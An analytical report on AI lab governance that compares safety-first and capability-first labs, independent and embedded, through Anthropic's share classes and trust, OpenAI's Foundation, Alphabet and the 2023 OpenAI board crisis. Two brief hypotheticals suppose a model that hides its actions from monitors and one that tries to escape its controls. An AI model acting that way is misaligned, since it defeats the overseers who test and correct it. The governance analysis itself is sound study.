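# Safety-first and capability-first AI labs: does it matter whether a lab is independent or part of a large technology company?

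## What makes a lab safety-first or capability-first, and independent or embedded?

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of its time. Some frontier labs are separate companies, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Others are units of larger firms. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft and Meta each run a lab. The leaders of most of these labs say that AI could do serious harm, but they differ in how much they let that concern slow them down. People who follow the industry often attribute the difference to ownership. Some argue that a lab with no parent is free to put caution ahead of sales, while others argue that a lab with a rich parent doesn't have to sell anything quickly.

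To check either view, we first have to separate a lab's corporate structure from its behaviour. "Independent" and "embedded" describe only the structure. An independent lab is its own company, with no parent that can appoint its leaders or set its budget, even if it depends on outside investors and suppliers. An embedded lab is a division or subsidiary of a larger company with other businesses.

"Safety-first" and "capability-first" describe how a lab acts when safety conflicts with speed, revenue or capability. A safety-first lab gives up one or more of these for safety, or has bound itself to do so. A lab that has never had to make such a sacrifice also qualifies if it has given someone the power to force one. A capability-first lab lets capability and product goals decide these conflicts and fits safety work around those goals, though it may still do a great deal of good safety work. The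 conflicts may be rare and are often out of public view, so it is hard to classify a lab from outside.

### How the labs came to exist

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build a general-purpose AI. They needed a backer who could pay for staff and computers, and in 2014 they sold the company to Google. In 2015 Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, started OpenAI with Sam Altman and a group of researchers, including Ilya Sutskever from Google, so that Google would not be alone in controlling the technology. They made it a nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, notes that the founders thought a charity could best steer the work while "unencumbered by profit incentives". Donations did not raise enough money, so OpenAI added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft became its main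 backer.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues after disagreements about its direction and about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites one account in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favoured commercialisation while Sutskever and his allies held to the nonprofit mission. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes SSI as a company that has one goal, one product and one roadmap and calls its approach "scale in peace".

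OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI each began as a correction to the lab before it. Each soon needed more computing power than its founders could pay for, and got it from a large technology company. The pattern continued in August 2026, when Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to co-found a lab called Discovery Loop. Dean explained that outside a public company the team can make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Alphabet is a founding investor in the new lab and will supply its cloud computing.

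The same week brought a change at the top of Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, without the title of chief executive. In late 2026 the owners and leaders of seven labs are these:

| Lab | Who owns or controls it | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own shareholders, with special voting powers for its founders and a trust | Dario Amodei |
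| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Sam Altman |
| Safe Superintelligence | Its founders and private investors, including Nvidia | Ilya Sutskever |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Koray Kavukcuoglu, with Demis Hassabis as chairman |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman, with Ali Farhadi leading the Superintelligence team |
| Meta's AI lab | Meta | Alexandr Wang |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk |

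This report counts OpenAI as independent, although the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and so resembles a parent. The Foundation's purpose is OpenAI's own mission, and it has no unrelated business whose interests could conflict with the lab's, so the report treats the two as one standalone organisation.

### Missions, and what the law asks of directors

It is hard to tell a lab's priorities or structure from its mission statement. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three. Google DeepMind wants to build AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", OpenAI owes its "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, and Anthropic exists to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind is a division of a for-profit corporation, OpenAI answers to a nonprofit, and Anthropic has a trust that picks directors, yet a reader could hardly match the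 missions to the labs without the names. The missions also don't rank their goals, so any of them could justify either hurrying because AI is expected to cure diseases or waiting because it is expected to escape control.

Legal form looks more solid because a court can enforce it. Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, have two main duties: a duty of care, to inform themselves properly before making decisions, and a duty of loyalty, to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. Judges give directors wide discretion over how to make a company prosper, so an ordinary board can lawfully hold back a dangerous product if it can tie the delay to the company's long-run value. Its legal position is much weaker if it says it is giving up shareholders' money for the good of humanity. A Delaware judge told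 the founders of Craigslist roughly this in 2010.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists the same three considerations. Delaware law does not say which interest should win. If directors have no personal stake and have informed themselves, their decision stands unless no person of sound judgment would have made it. Although Anthropic's mission names humanity, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. In practice, the legal form protects directors from their own shareholders if they choose safety over profit, but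 it does very little to stop them from choosing profit.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) probably overstates the case in calling Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. OpenAI's operating company, which is controlled by the foundation, has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. A company can also drop the status. Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent, in April 2023 and gave that up in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation a year later.

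Lévesque argues that training AI is so expensive that every lab must keep raising money, and that all of them eventually resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". If that is right, no safety-first lab exists at present. The financial pressure is real. Lévesque notes that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But a need for money only explains why a lab might put financial interest first, so judging whether it did requires looking at its decisions.

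### Three tests that look at conduct

One sign that a lab puts safety first is that it has given something up for safety, such as a model it held back, a customer it turned down, or a capability it left out. The loss has to be real and safety has to be the reason for it, but outsiders often cannot establish the reason. Nolan reported in August 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June launch target. A delay for safety would look the same to outsiders, but Nolan mentions this one among Google's difficulties, alongside the loss of senior researchers, and does not suggest that caution caused it.

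Another is who has the power to stop a release. The organisation chart gives part of the answer, but it matters as much whether the people who would lose money can remove the person with that power, and whether that person has kept the power after using it. OpenAI's board had the formal right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in 2023. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of about 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors lost their seats. The dispute was over Altman's candour with the board rather than a particular model, but a board that cannot enforce a dismissal would presumably also have trouble halting a lucrative product.

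The last test is how a lab divides its researchers and computing power. Both are scarce, so the share that goes to technical safety research (work on making AI systems do what people intend, understanding them, and detecting or limiting dangerous behaviour) is a fair measure of the lab's priorities. It is also the easiest measure to misrepresent. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab can count that work as safety research or product development.

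Suppose a telephone company owns Marlow AI, an invented lab with 1,000 researchers. In spring, Marlow's testers find that a new model gives beginners useful help with growing a pathogen. Marlow holds the model back for ten weeks to fix this and loses $60 million in subscriptions. This is a real sacrifice for safety, but the head of safety could only ask for the delay, and the parent company's chief executive could have refused. Fifty researchers and 4% of the chips are assigned to safety research, and much of that work is on stopping the chatbot from being rude, which customers wanted anyway. Marlow is therefore a capability-first lab that once made a good decision. It would move closer to being safety-first if the head of safety had a veto and protection from dismissal for using it, even under the same owner. If the telephone company instead sold Marlow on the stock market and changed nothing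 else, Marlow would be independent but still capability-first.

### Where seven labs stand

Real labs are harder to classify than Marlow because much of the evidence is private. A question mark means that informed people could reasonably disagree about the classification.

| | Safety-first | Capability-first |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Anthropic (?), Safe Superintelligence (?) | OpenAI (?) |
| Embedded | none clearly | Google DeepMind (?), Microsoft AI (?), Meta's AI lab, xAI |

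Anthropic's claim to be safety-first rests mainly on limits it has placed on itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the company's share filing to challenge this claim. It finds that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Some of this may be because lawyers write such filings to keep investors from suing. But one of Mowshowitz's points bears directly on what makes a lab safety-first. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators without waiting for other labs, though it believes the whole industry must pace the development of frontier models together or not at all.

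Anthropic's defenders answer that a careful lab that slows down alone hands the lead to careless ones. The main dispute over Anthropic is therefore whether keeping up with rivals counts as a safety measure. If it does, almost any racing is compatible with being safety-first, and the term means little. But if it doesn't, a lab could earn the label through a sacrifice that leaves the world no safer. This report uses the stricter definition, which is based on what the lab itself gave up. Anthropic still qualifies as safety-first because of its trust, though its pace leaves some doubt.

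SSI has forgone revenue altogether. It had neither income nor a product when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, according to 机器之心. But it could still be pursuing capability, since a company with nothing to sell can use all its chips to build a more powerful model. SSI also published no research in its first two years, so outsiders had nothing to apply the tests to. Even calling it a frontier lab means guessing at what it has not made public. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), published in late August, describes a first product only as a possibility.

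OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that gets close to human-level AI first, and a committee of its foundation oversees safety across the whole organisation. Its nonprofit is its mission guardian, a body that doesn't answer to investors and has the power to put the mission ahead of their returns. But when the nonprofit's control got in the way of fundraising, the leaders' first response was to try to end that control, which tips OpenAI towards capability-first. According to the Future of Life Institute, they proposed the change in December 2024, calling it necessary for raising money, and dropped it in May 2025 under outside pressure.

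The dispute over Google DeepMind depends on how one interprets the summer's reshuffle. Hassabis, who told staff that human-level AI is close and that getting the next steps right is critical for humanity, now has a senior post devoted to such questions, free of product deadlines. A less charitable interpretation is that the founder who talks most about the stakes no longer runs the models. Kavukcuoglu runs them and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so the person with the final say on a release is also responsible for advertising and search.

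Microsoft AI's public warnings contrast with its business. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) compares Suleyman's warning that AI improving AI is a dangerous capability with Microsoft's race to the frontier and its rollout of AI agents in Windows 11. Farhadi told Foley (2026), in an interview for *Microsoft 2.5*, that the long-term mission is self-sufficiency, with Microsoft building its own frontier models, which is a capability goal. Suleyman may be entirely sincere, but so far outsiders can't see anything Microsoft has given up because of his concerns.

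Few people dispute that xAI is capability-first, since it dropped its legal commitment while it was still independent. Meta is classed as capability-first partly by default, because it is an ordinary for-profit company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and no one is charged with protecting a mission.

The grid shows that the two distinctions are separate. OpenAI and Anthropic share a row but sit in different columns, and xAI later changed rows without having been safety-first in either, as far as anyone can tell from its legal form. The empty box, for embedded safety-first labs, is harder to interpret. It might mean that parent companies do not tolerate such labs, but it might equally be chance, since there are only four embedded labs and two of them are in dispute.

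### Independence comes in degrees

The grid's rows are cruder than its columns in one respect, because "independent" covers very different situations. Outsiders can own a lab, hold voting rights in it, fund it, supply its computers or buy from it, and few labs are free of outsiders in all five ways.

Owning part of a company usually brings votes. Fan and Nguyen explain that in a typical start-up, the venture capital firms that invest take seats on the board and often hold most of the voting power, so they can hire and fire the managers. Anthropic has separated ownership from votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. Another class, held mostly by strategic business partners, carries a share of the profits and almost no votes. A company can therefore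 own a large part of Anthropic and have no say in choosing its directors.

Funding is a looser tie, but it still constrains a lab. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic and that Google holds a large stake. Augment is an investor marketplace that reconstructed the filing before the official version came out, so its account is only a rough guide. Independent labs are least independent in their need for computing power, which Amazon and Google also sell. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing and has $131 billion in hand. Anthropic will have to earn or raise the difference, which limits how long it could stop selling new models even if its directors wanted to.

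SSI, by contrast, has no customers to please but depends heavily on its suppliers. It trained mainly on Google's chips until July 2026, when Nvidia invested. 余 (2026) reports in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Nvidia invested $5 billion and got a rare look at SSI's secret research. SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

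Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google use venture investments and the cloud to exert quite a lot of control over AI companies they do not own. The events of November 2023 partly support this. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and the employees' letter cited its assurance that there would be places for everyone else, which made their threat to leave believable. Even so, Microsoft could not appoint OpenAI's chief executive or order it to release a model, while Pichai can do both at Google DeepMind. That difference is big enough to justify still classifying OpenAI as independent and Google DeepMind as embedded.

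Embedded labs also differ in how they relate to their parent companies. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more autonomy from Google, until Google merged the lab with its other AI research group in 2023. xAI gained a parent company when it became part of SpaceX, but Musk already ran both companies and remained in charge of xAI.

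## Can anyone at a lab overrule investors for the sake of safety?

Investors control an ordinary company through its board. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive decides when a model is ready to sell. Investors seldom have to give orders, because the directors and the chief executive know who could replace them. A company that wants safety concerns to be able to override investors' wishes can have someone other than investors choose the directors, or it can give someone a veto over particular decisions. Anthropic has done the first, OpenAI has done both, and Alphabet has done neither.

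### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Outsiders knew little about Anthropic's arrangements until it filed its share-sale prospectus on October 26, 2026. Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust opaque because it could fill most of the board under rules Anthropic had not disclosed. The prospectus describes those rules. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Anthropic also filed the trust's agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits.

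Anthropic divides its stock into five classes, some of which carry money and some of which carry power:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
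| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of the board seats | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the remaining board seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The F share gives the founders a majority in any general vote, regardless of how much of the company they own. New stock can't dilute it, as Lichtenberg explains, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Each has pledged to give away 80%. At the time of the filing, each held about 240 million Class A shares, which gave the seven founders roughly 13% of the company in total, based on the share count in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026)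 reports that the group excludes Mann, whom Anthropic still describes as a co-founder.

Rijo found that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. But business partners have some leverage even without votes. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and a company that needs the money will care about those targets whoever elects its board.

Anthropic has since sold the shares. An amended filing in early November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Another on November 10 proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, and on November 18 Anthropic (2026) set the final price at $83 for 980 million shares. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports proceeds of $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going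 public. The buyers got about 7% of the company, and they can't win a general vote that the founders oppose.

### How a board of seven would vote

Before the sale, Anthropic's board had seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) worked out who filled them. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders, who are usually venture investors, had apparently elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty. On a board of the same size after the sale, the trust fills four seats and a general shareholder vote fills the other three. The founders' share normally decides that vote.

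Suppose tests show that a new model sometimes hides its actions from the people monitoring it. The chief executive wants to release it within the week, and the founders and outside investors agree. The four directors elected by the trust can outvote the other three and order a delay. If the chief executive refuses, they can dismiss him. The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove them, because Class T directors answer to the trust.

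The trust can lose its board majority just by being slow to fill an empty seat. If its three remaining directors vote against releasing a model and the three other directors vote for it, the chief executive breaks the tie under the rules before the share sale, and the model is released. Anthropic was in this position for months after Jay Kreps, another director from the trust's side of the board, resigned in May 2026. The trust had not replaced him by early October.

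The founders' departure would change the other three seats but not the trust's four:

| Situation | Who fills four seats | Who fills three seats |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the founders agree | The trust | The founders |
| The founders can't reach a majority | The trust | Class A shareholders, because the F share's votes follow theirs |
| Fewer than three founders remain for 90 days | The trust | Class A shareholders, because the F share ends |

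The F share could remain in force after most of the founders have left. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote it, so if only three were left, two people could control 50.1% of the votes. Once the share ends, the board splits into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, since an unfriendly shareholder can replace only about a third of the board in a year. At Anthropic, the trust would hold most of the seats anyway. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic while they stay, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left.

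### Who can overrule the trust?

The trust influences Anthropic almost entirely through the directors it picks. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy decide whether to deploy a model, then inform the board and the trust before going ahead. The trust also sees the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and Anthropic consults it on changes to the policy. This gives the trustees time to object but no veto. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace directors, who may know more about the business than about the model.

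The trustees may lack the expertise to spot a technical danger. The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the economist Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them is an AI safety researcher, though one of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, was. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The lack of safety expertise may not matter much if the trustees' job is to choose sensible directors and ask for expert advice, but it would matter in an emergency, when they would have to judge whether Anthropic's own researchers were wrong.

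Shareholders can't vote a trustee out. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trust picks its own members, as it did when it appointed Bernanke in July 2026. Trustees have no financial stake, so they don't get richer by approving a release. These protections are better than those of an ordinary independent director, who usually owns shares and depends on shareholders' votes.

But a group that can't dismiss the trustees may still be able to override them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, objected that outsiders didn't know how large the majority had to be, so they couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.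 The prospectus seems to narrow the group that can override the trust. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can do so if they act together. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' stock as a way of breaking ties on some corporate issues.

This protects the trust from outside investors, who can't override it without the people who work at Anthropic, but it doesn't protect the trust from those insiders. Founders and employees know most about the models and may care most about safety, which is presumably why Anthropic trusts them with this power. They also own a lot of stock, and a long pause would cost many of them a large part of their wealth. If the company's leaders and staff disagreed with the trust over safety, the trust could lose under the rules as well as in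 practice.

If the Class T share ended up with someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But those provisions let directors decide how to balance that purpose against profit, so they would restrain such an owner only a little.

### OpenAI's Foundation has more power and less distance

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the shares in the operating company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint all the directors of OpenAI Group and remove them at any time.

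On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has a stronger position than the Anthropic trust. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders choose the others. No founder or investor has a reserved seat on OpenAI's board, and shareholders can't fill a seat against the Foundation's wishes. If the Foundation wanted a chief executive who would slow down, it could appoint a whole board that agreed.

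The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before they agreed not to challenge the restructuring. The most important concerns a safety and security committee that belongs to the Foundation rather than the company. The committee can require OpenAI to fix a problem before releasing a model, or halt the release altogether, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time. He sat on the Foundation's board but was only an observer on the company's.

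Another condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, without the usual balancing against shareholders' returns. A director who approved a risky launch because a delay would cost $2 billion would break this rule, whereas a director of another public benefit corporation could defend the same choice as a reasonable balance. The rule is hard to enforce because a director can usually find a reason that refers to the mission, such as the benefit to humanity of earlier access to a useful medical tool.

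The Foundation's main weakness is that it isn't very separate from the company it controls. When the new structure began, nearly all its directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so they were in effect supervising themselves. The Foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. Its wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, which it plans to use to fund medical research and other charitable work. A director could sincerely believe that a higher share price serves humanity because it would give the Foundation more to give away. This makes it harder for directors, even those who own no shares, to notice when they are choosing between money and the mission.

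OpenAI also took the word "safely" out of its mission statement during the restructuring. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that this mattered little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation keeps its veto on safety matters. Fried was more worried about a future sale of shares to the public. He said OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to get a reasonable price.

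In Anthropic's share sale, investors paid $5 above the top of the proposed range for shares with almost no power over the board. We can't know what they would have paid without the trust and the F share, but the unusual control structure clearly didn't deter them. That makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it can't raise money unless the Foundation gives way. However, some buyers may have accepted the trust because they doubt it will ever cost them money. If so, the price is weak evidence of what they would pay for shares in a company whose safety overseers actually used their power.

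### Alphabet has controlling founders and no guardian

Alphabet also lets a few people outvote everyone else. Its Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold most of the Class B shares and just over half of all the votes, so they can elect every director. If they wanted Google DeepMind to hold back its next model, they could choose a board that would order it.

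Founders at both Alphabet and Anthropic have a narrow majority of the general votes and can ignore a fund manager who wants faster growth. This freedom protects whatever the founders want, which might be safety, market share or a race with a rival. It can therefore protect the mission, as supporters of founder control often assume, but it doesn't always. At Alphabet, nobody outside the founders' control has the job of checking which of these aims the founders are pursuing, and no document puts an AI mission above the company's other interests. DeepMind's leaders tried for years to get oversight boards with real authority over their work, but failed.

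At Alphabet, founders' extra votes come with Class B shares, which generally turn into ordinary shares when sold, so Page and Brin have to keep a large fortune in the company to stay in control. Anthropic's F share has no value of its own, so the founders could give away nearly all their other shares and still vote it. That removes a motive to put returns first, but it also means a founder with few shares left would lose little if they were wrong and the company did badly.

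Anthropic therefore differs from Alphabet mainly in having the trust. With the F share but no trust, Anthropic would be a public benefit corporation controlled by its founders, who could resolve any conflict as they liked.

### What happened when a board used its power

OpenAI's board tested its power over the company in November 2023, two years before the restructuring, when the nonprofit still had complete control. The board's six members were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On November 17 the other four members dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman, explaining only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote and no legal right to reverse the decision.

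Investors didn't need formal power over OpenAI's board to reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many employees also stood to make money from a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board named two temporary chief executives in two days and never explained the dismissal publicly in detail. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors behind it, changed his mind and signed the staff's letter against the board. When Altman returned, Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat.

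OpenAI's board could appoint a chief executive, but it couldn't make engineers work for that person. Its threat was also too extreme to be believable, because if everyone left, the nonprofit would control a company with no staff, and Microsoft would have the researchers without the nonprofit's obligations. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That may have been correct under the charter, but it wasn't likely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

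The episode is a weaker guide to how a dispute over a dangerous model would go. Employees could not easily judge Altman's candour, and the board asked them to take its word. Test results are easier to show, so a board that published evidence that a model had tried to escape its controls, and asked only for a two-month delay, would probably keep more of the staff on its side. Employees who wouldn't accept the loss of a popular leader might well accept a late launch. The board was also small and inexperienced and had no successor the staff would accept, so a better-prepared board might have won.

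Anthropic's design leaves the same danger in place. If the trust set its directors against the chief executive, it would still have to keep the researchers, whom other labs would be glad to hire. Rijo notes that employees lose their Class E votes if they join a rival, but that loss will matter little to someone who has already decided to leave. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concludes more generally that real power in an AI company may not match what is on paper. If anything, Anthropic's rules make some of that power formal, since its leaders and employees can win by voting, where OpenAI's won by threatening to quit.

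### Musk v. OpenAI

In August 2024 Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in federal court to enforce its mission. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then used it to build a business for themselves and Microsoft. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding.

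OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit, but no court decided whether its leaders had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose, so the case offers little guidance on how far a nonprofit may drift from its mission. Musk was a founder with ample money for lawyers and a rival lab of his own, and even he couldn't get a ruling on that question. Smaller donors would have a harder time, and the public can't sue at all. The conditions that the attorneys general set in 2025 remain the main outside check on the Foundation.

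### The argument that guardians do too little

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of socially responsible companies to become less responsible. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and expresses doubt that their unusual structures will hold.

The first premise is that if a company gives up profit for its mission, someone who cares only about money can make it more valuable by dropping the mission. Suppose a lab would be worth $900 billion with its safety commitments and $1 trillion without them. A buyer who takes over the company, an executive who persuades the board, or staff who own stock could share in the extra $100 billion if they can remove the commitments. The second premise is that the guardian gains nothing comparable by resisting,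 and needs these same people to fund and run the lab. The third is that the law won't prevent the change, since directors have wide discretion over how to balance purpose and profit. If all of this is true, those who gain from dropping the mission can keep trying until they succeed, so the guardian has to stop every attempt.

The premise about the law is the least secure. When OpenAI's leaders tried to end the nonprofit's control, they had the motive that the argument predicts, but they gave up after talks with the attorneys general and public criticism. So the drift isn't inevitable. But the case gives little reason to rely on mission guardians, because the guardian had gone along with the plan to give up its control, and outsiders stopped it. OpenAI could also be an exception, because it began as a charity, which gave state officials authority over its assets. They don't have the same authority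 over Anthropic, which was never a charity.

Anthropic's structure does block the route Hart and Zingales mainly had in mind, a takeover in which each small shareholder accepts a high bid because refusing alone wouldn't change anything. Nobody can take over Anthropic by buying its Class A shares, since those can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes or elect the trust's directors. But employees, lenders and suppliers of computing power can still exert pressure. A company can gradually weaken its safety practices without any vote or takeover, through decisions that each look reasonable, such as shortening a test period or loosening the definition of an unacceptable risk. To stop this, the trust would have to notice the trend and choose one decision to oppose.

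It is hard to say what would refute the argument for amoral drift, because an effective guardian can look the same from outside as one that does nothing. If executives don't propose what they know the guardian will reject, it may never have to block anything. The best evidence against amoral drift would be a case in which a guardian forced a lab to accept a large loss for safety and kept its power afterwards. No such case is publicly known at Anthropic or OpenAI.

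### The argument that guardians can do too much

Writing in May 2026, Fried and his co-author Reiter worry instead that a mission guardian can use its power in ways that damage the company and defeat the mission it is supposed to protect. They use an ice cream company as their main example.

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission and the integrity of its brand to an independent board, whose members largely choose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories occupied by Israel, saying that sales there were inconsistent with its values. Several American states responded by withdrawing pension money from Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The independent board sued Unilever and later settled.

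Fried and Reiter apply this argument to AI. Founders write a mission in broad language and hand it to guardians whom investors can't remove. "The world's going to change", Fried told Fortune, and the guardians then have to decide what the mission means in situations nobody foresaw, as happened at Ben & Jerry's. Because the guardians don't bear the financial cost of a mistake, little stops them from making an expensive one. When they force the company to give up business, rivals without guardians take it. The harm happens anyway, and the one company that cared about it has less money, fewer researchers and less influence.

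The argument depends mostly on its last step, which is sometimes right. Suppose a guarded lab turns down a $200 million contract to build a surveillance system, and a rival with an equally good model signs it a month later. The guarded lab's refusal may be worth something morally, but the people under surveillance are no better off.

If the guarded lab has a model six months ahead of all its rivals and holds it back for three months because it helps people break into computer systems, no rival can fill the gap. Companies get three more months to repair their software, which is what the guardian wanted. A guardian can also succeed when the danger comes from the lab's own conduct, such as poor security around a powerful model, because a rival that takes over the lab's customers doesn't thereby recreate its accident. Whether guardians defeat themselves therefore depends on what the lab gives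 up and how closely its rivals follow. Rivals often follow frontier labs closely, so Fried and Reiter have a point about many commercial decisions, but less of one about accidents.

The argument also isn't specific to guardians. If rivals will always take up the business a careful company forgoes, a chief executive who turns down dangerous business achieves no more than a board of trustees who force the decision. The argument therefore counts against any lab slowing down alone, and it is a reason to want rules for all of them. The risk specific to guardians is that people who don't bear the consequences of their mistakes will misread the mission, whereas a founder with a fortune in the company has a reason to be careful.

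The Ben & Jerry's case is also weaker evidence of overreach than it first appears. The board wanted to end sales in the occupied territories, but Unilever kept them going because it owned the business and could sell part of it over the board's objection. In late 2025 the next parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced term limits that forced out the board's chair. The board was a guardian inside an embedded company and repeatedly lost to the owner, so someone who believes in amoral drift could use the same facts to argue that guardians do too little.

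### What the few cases can support

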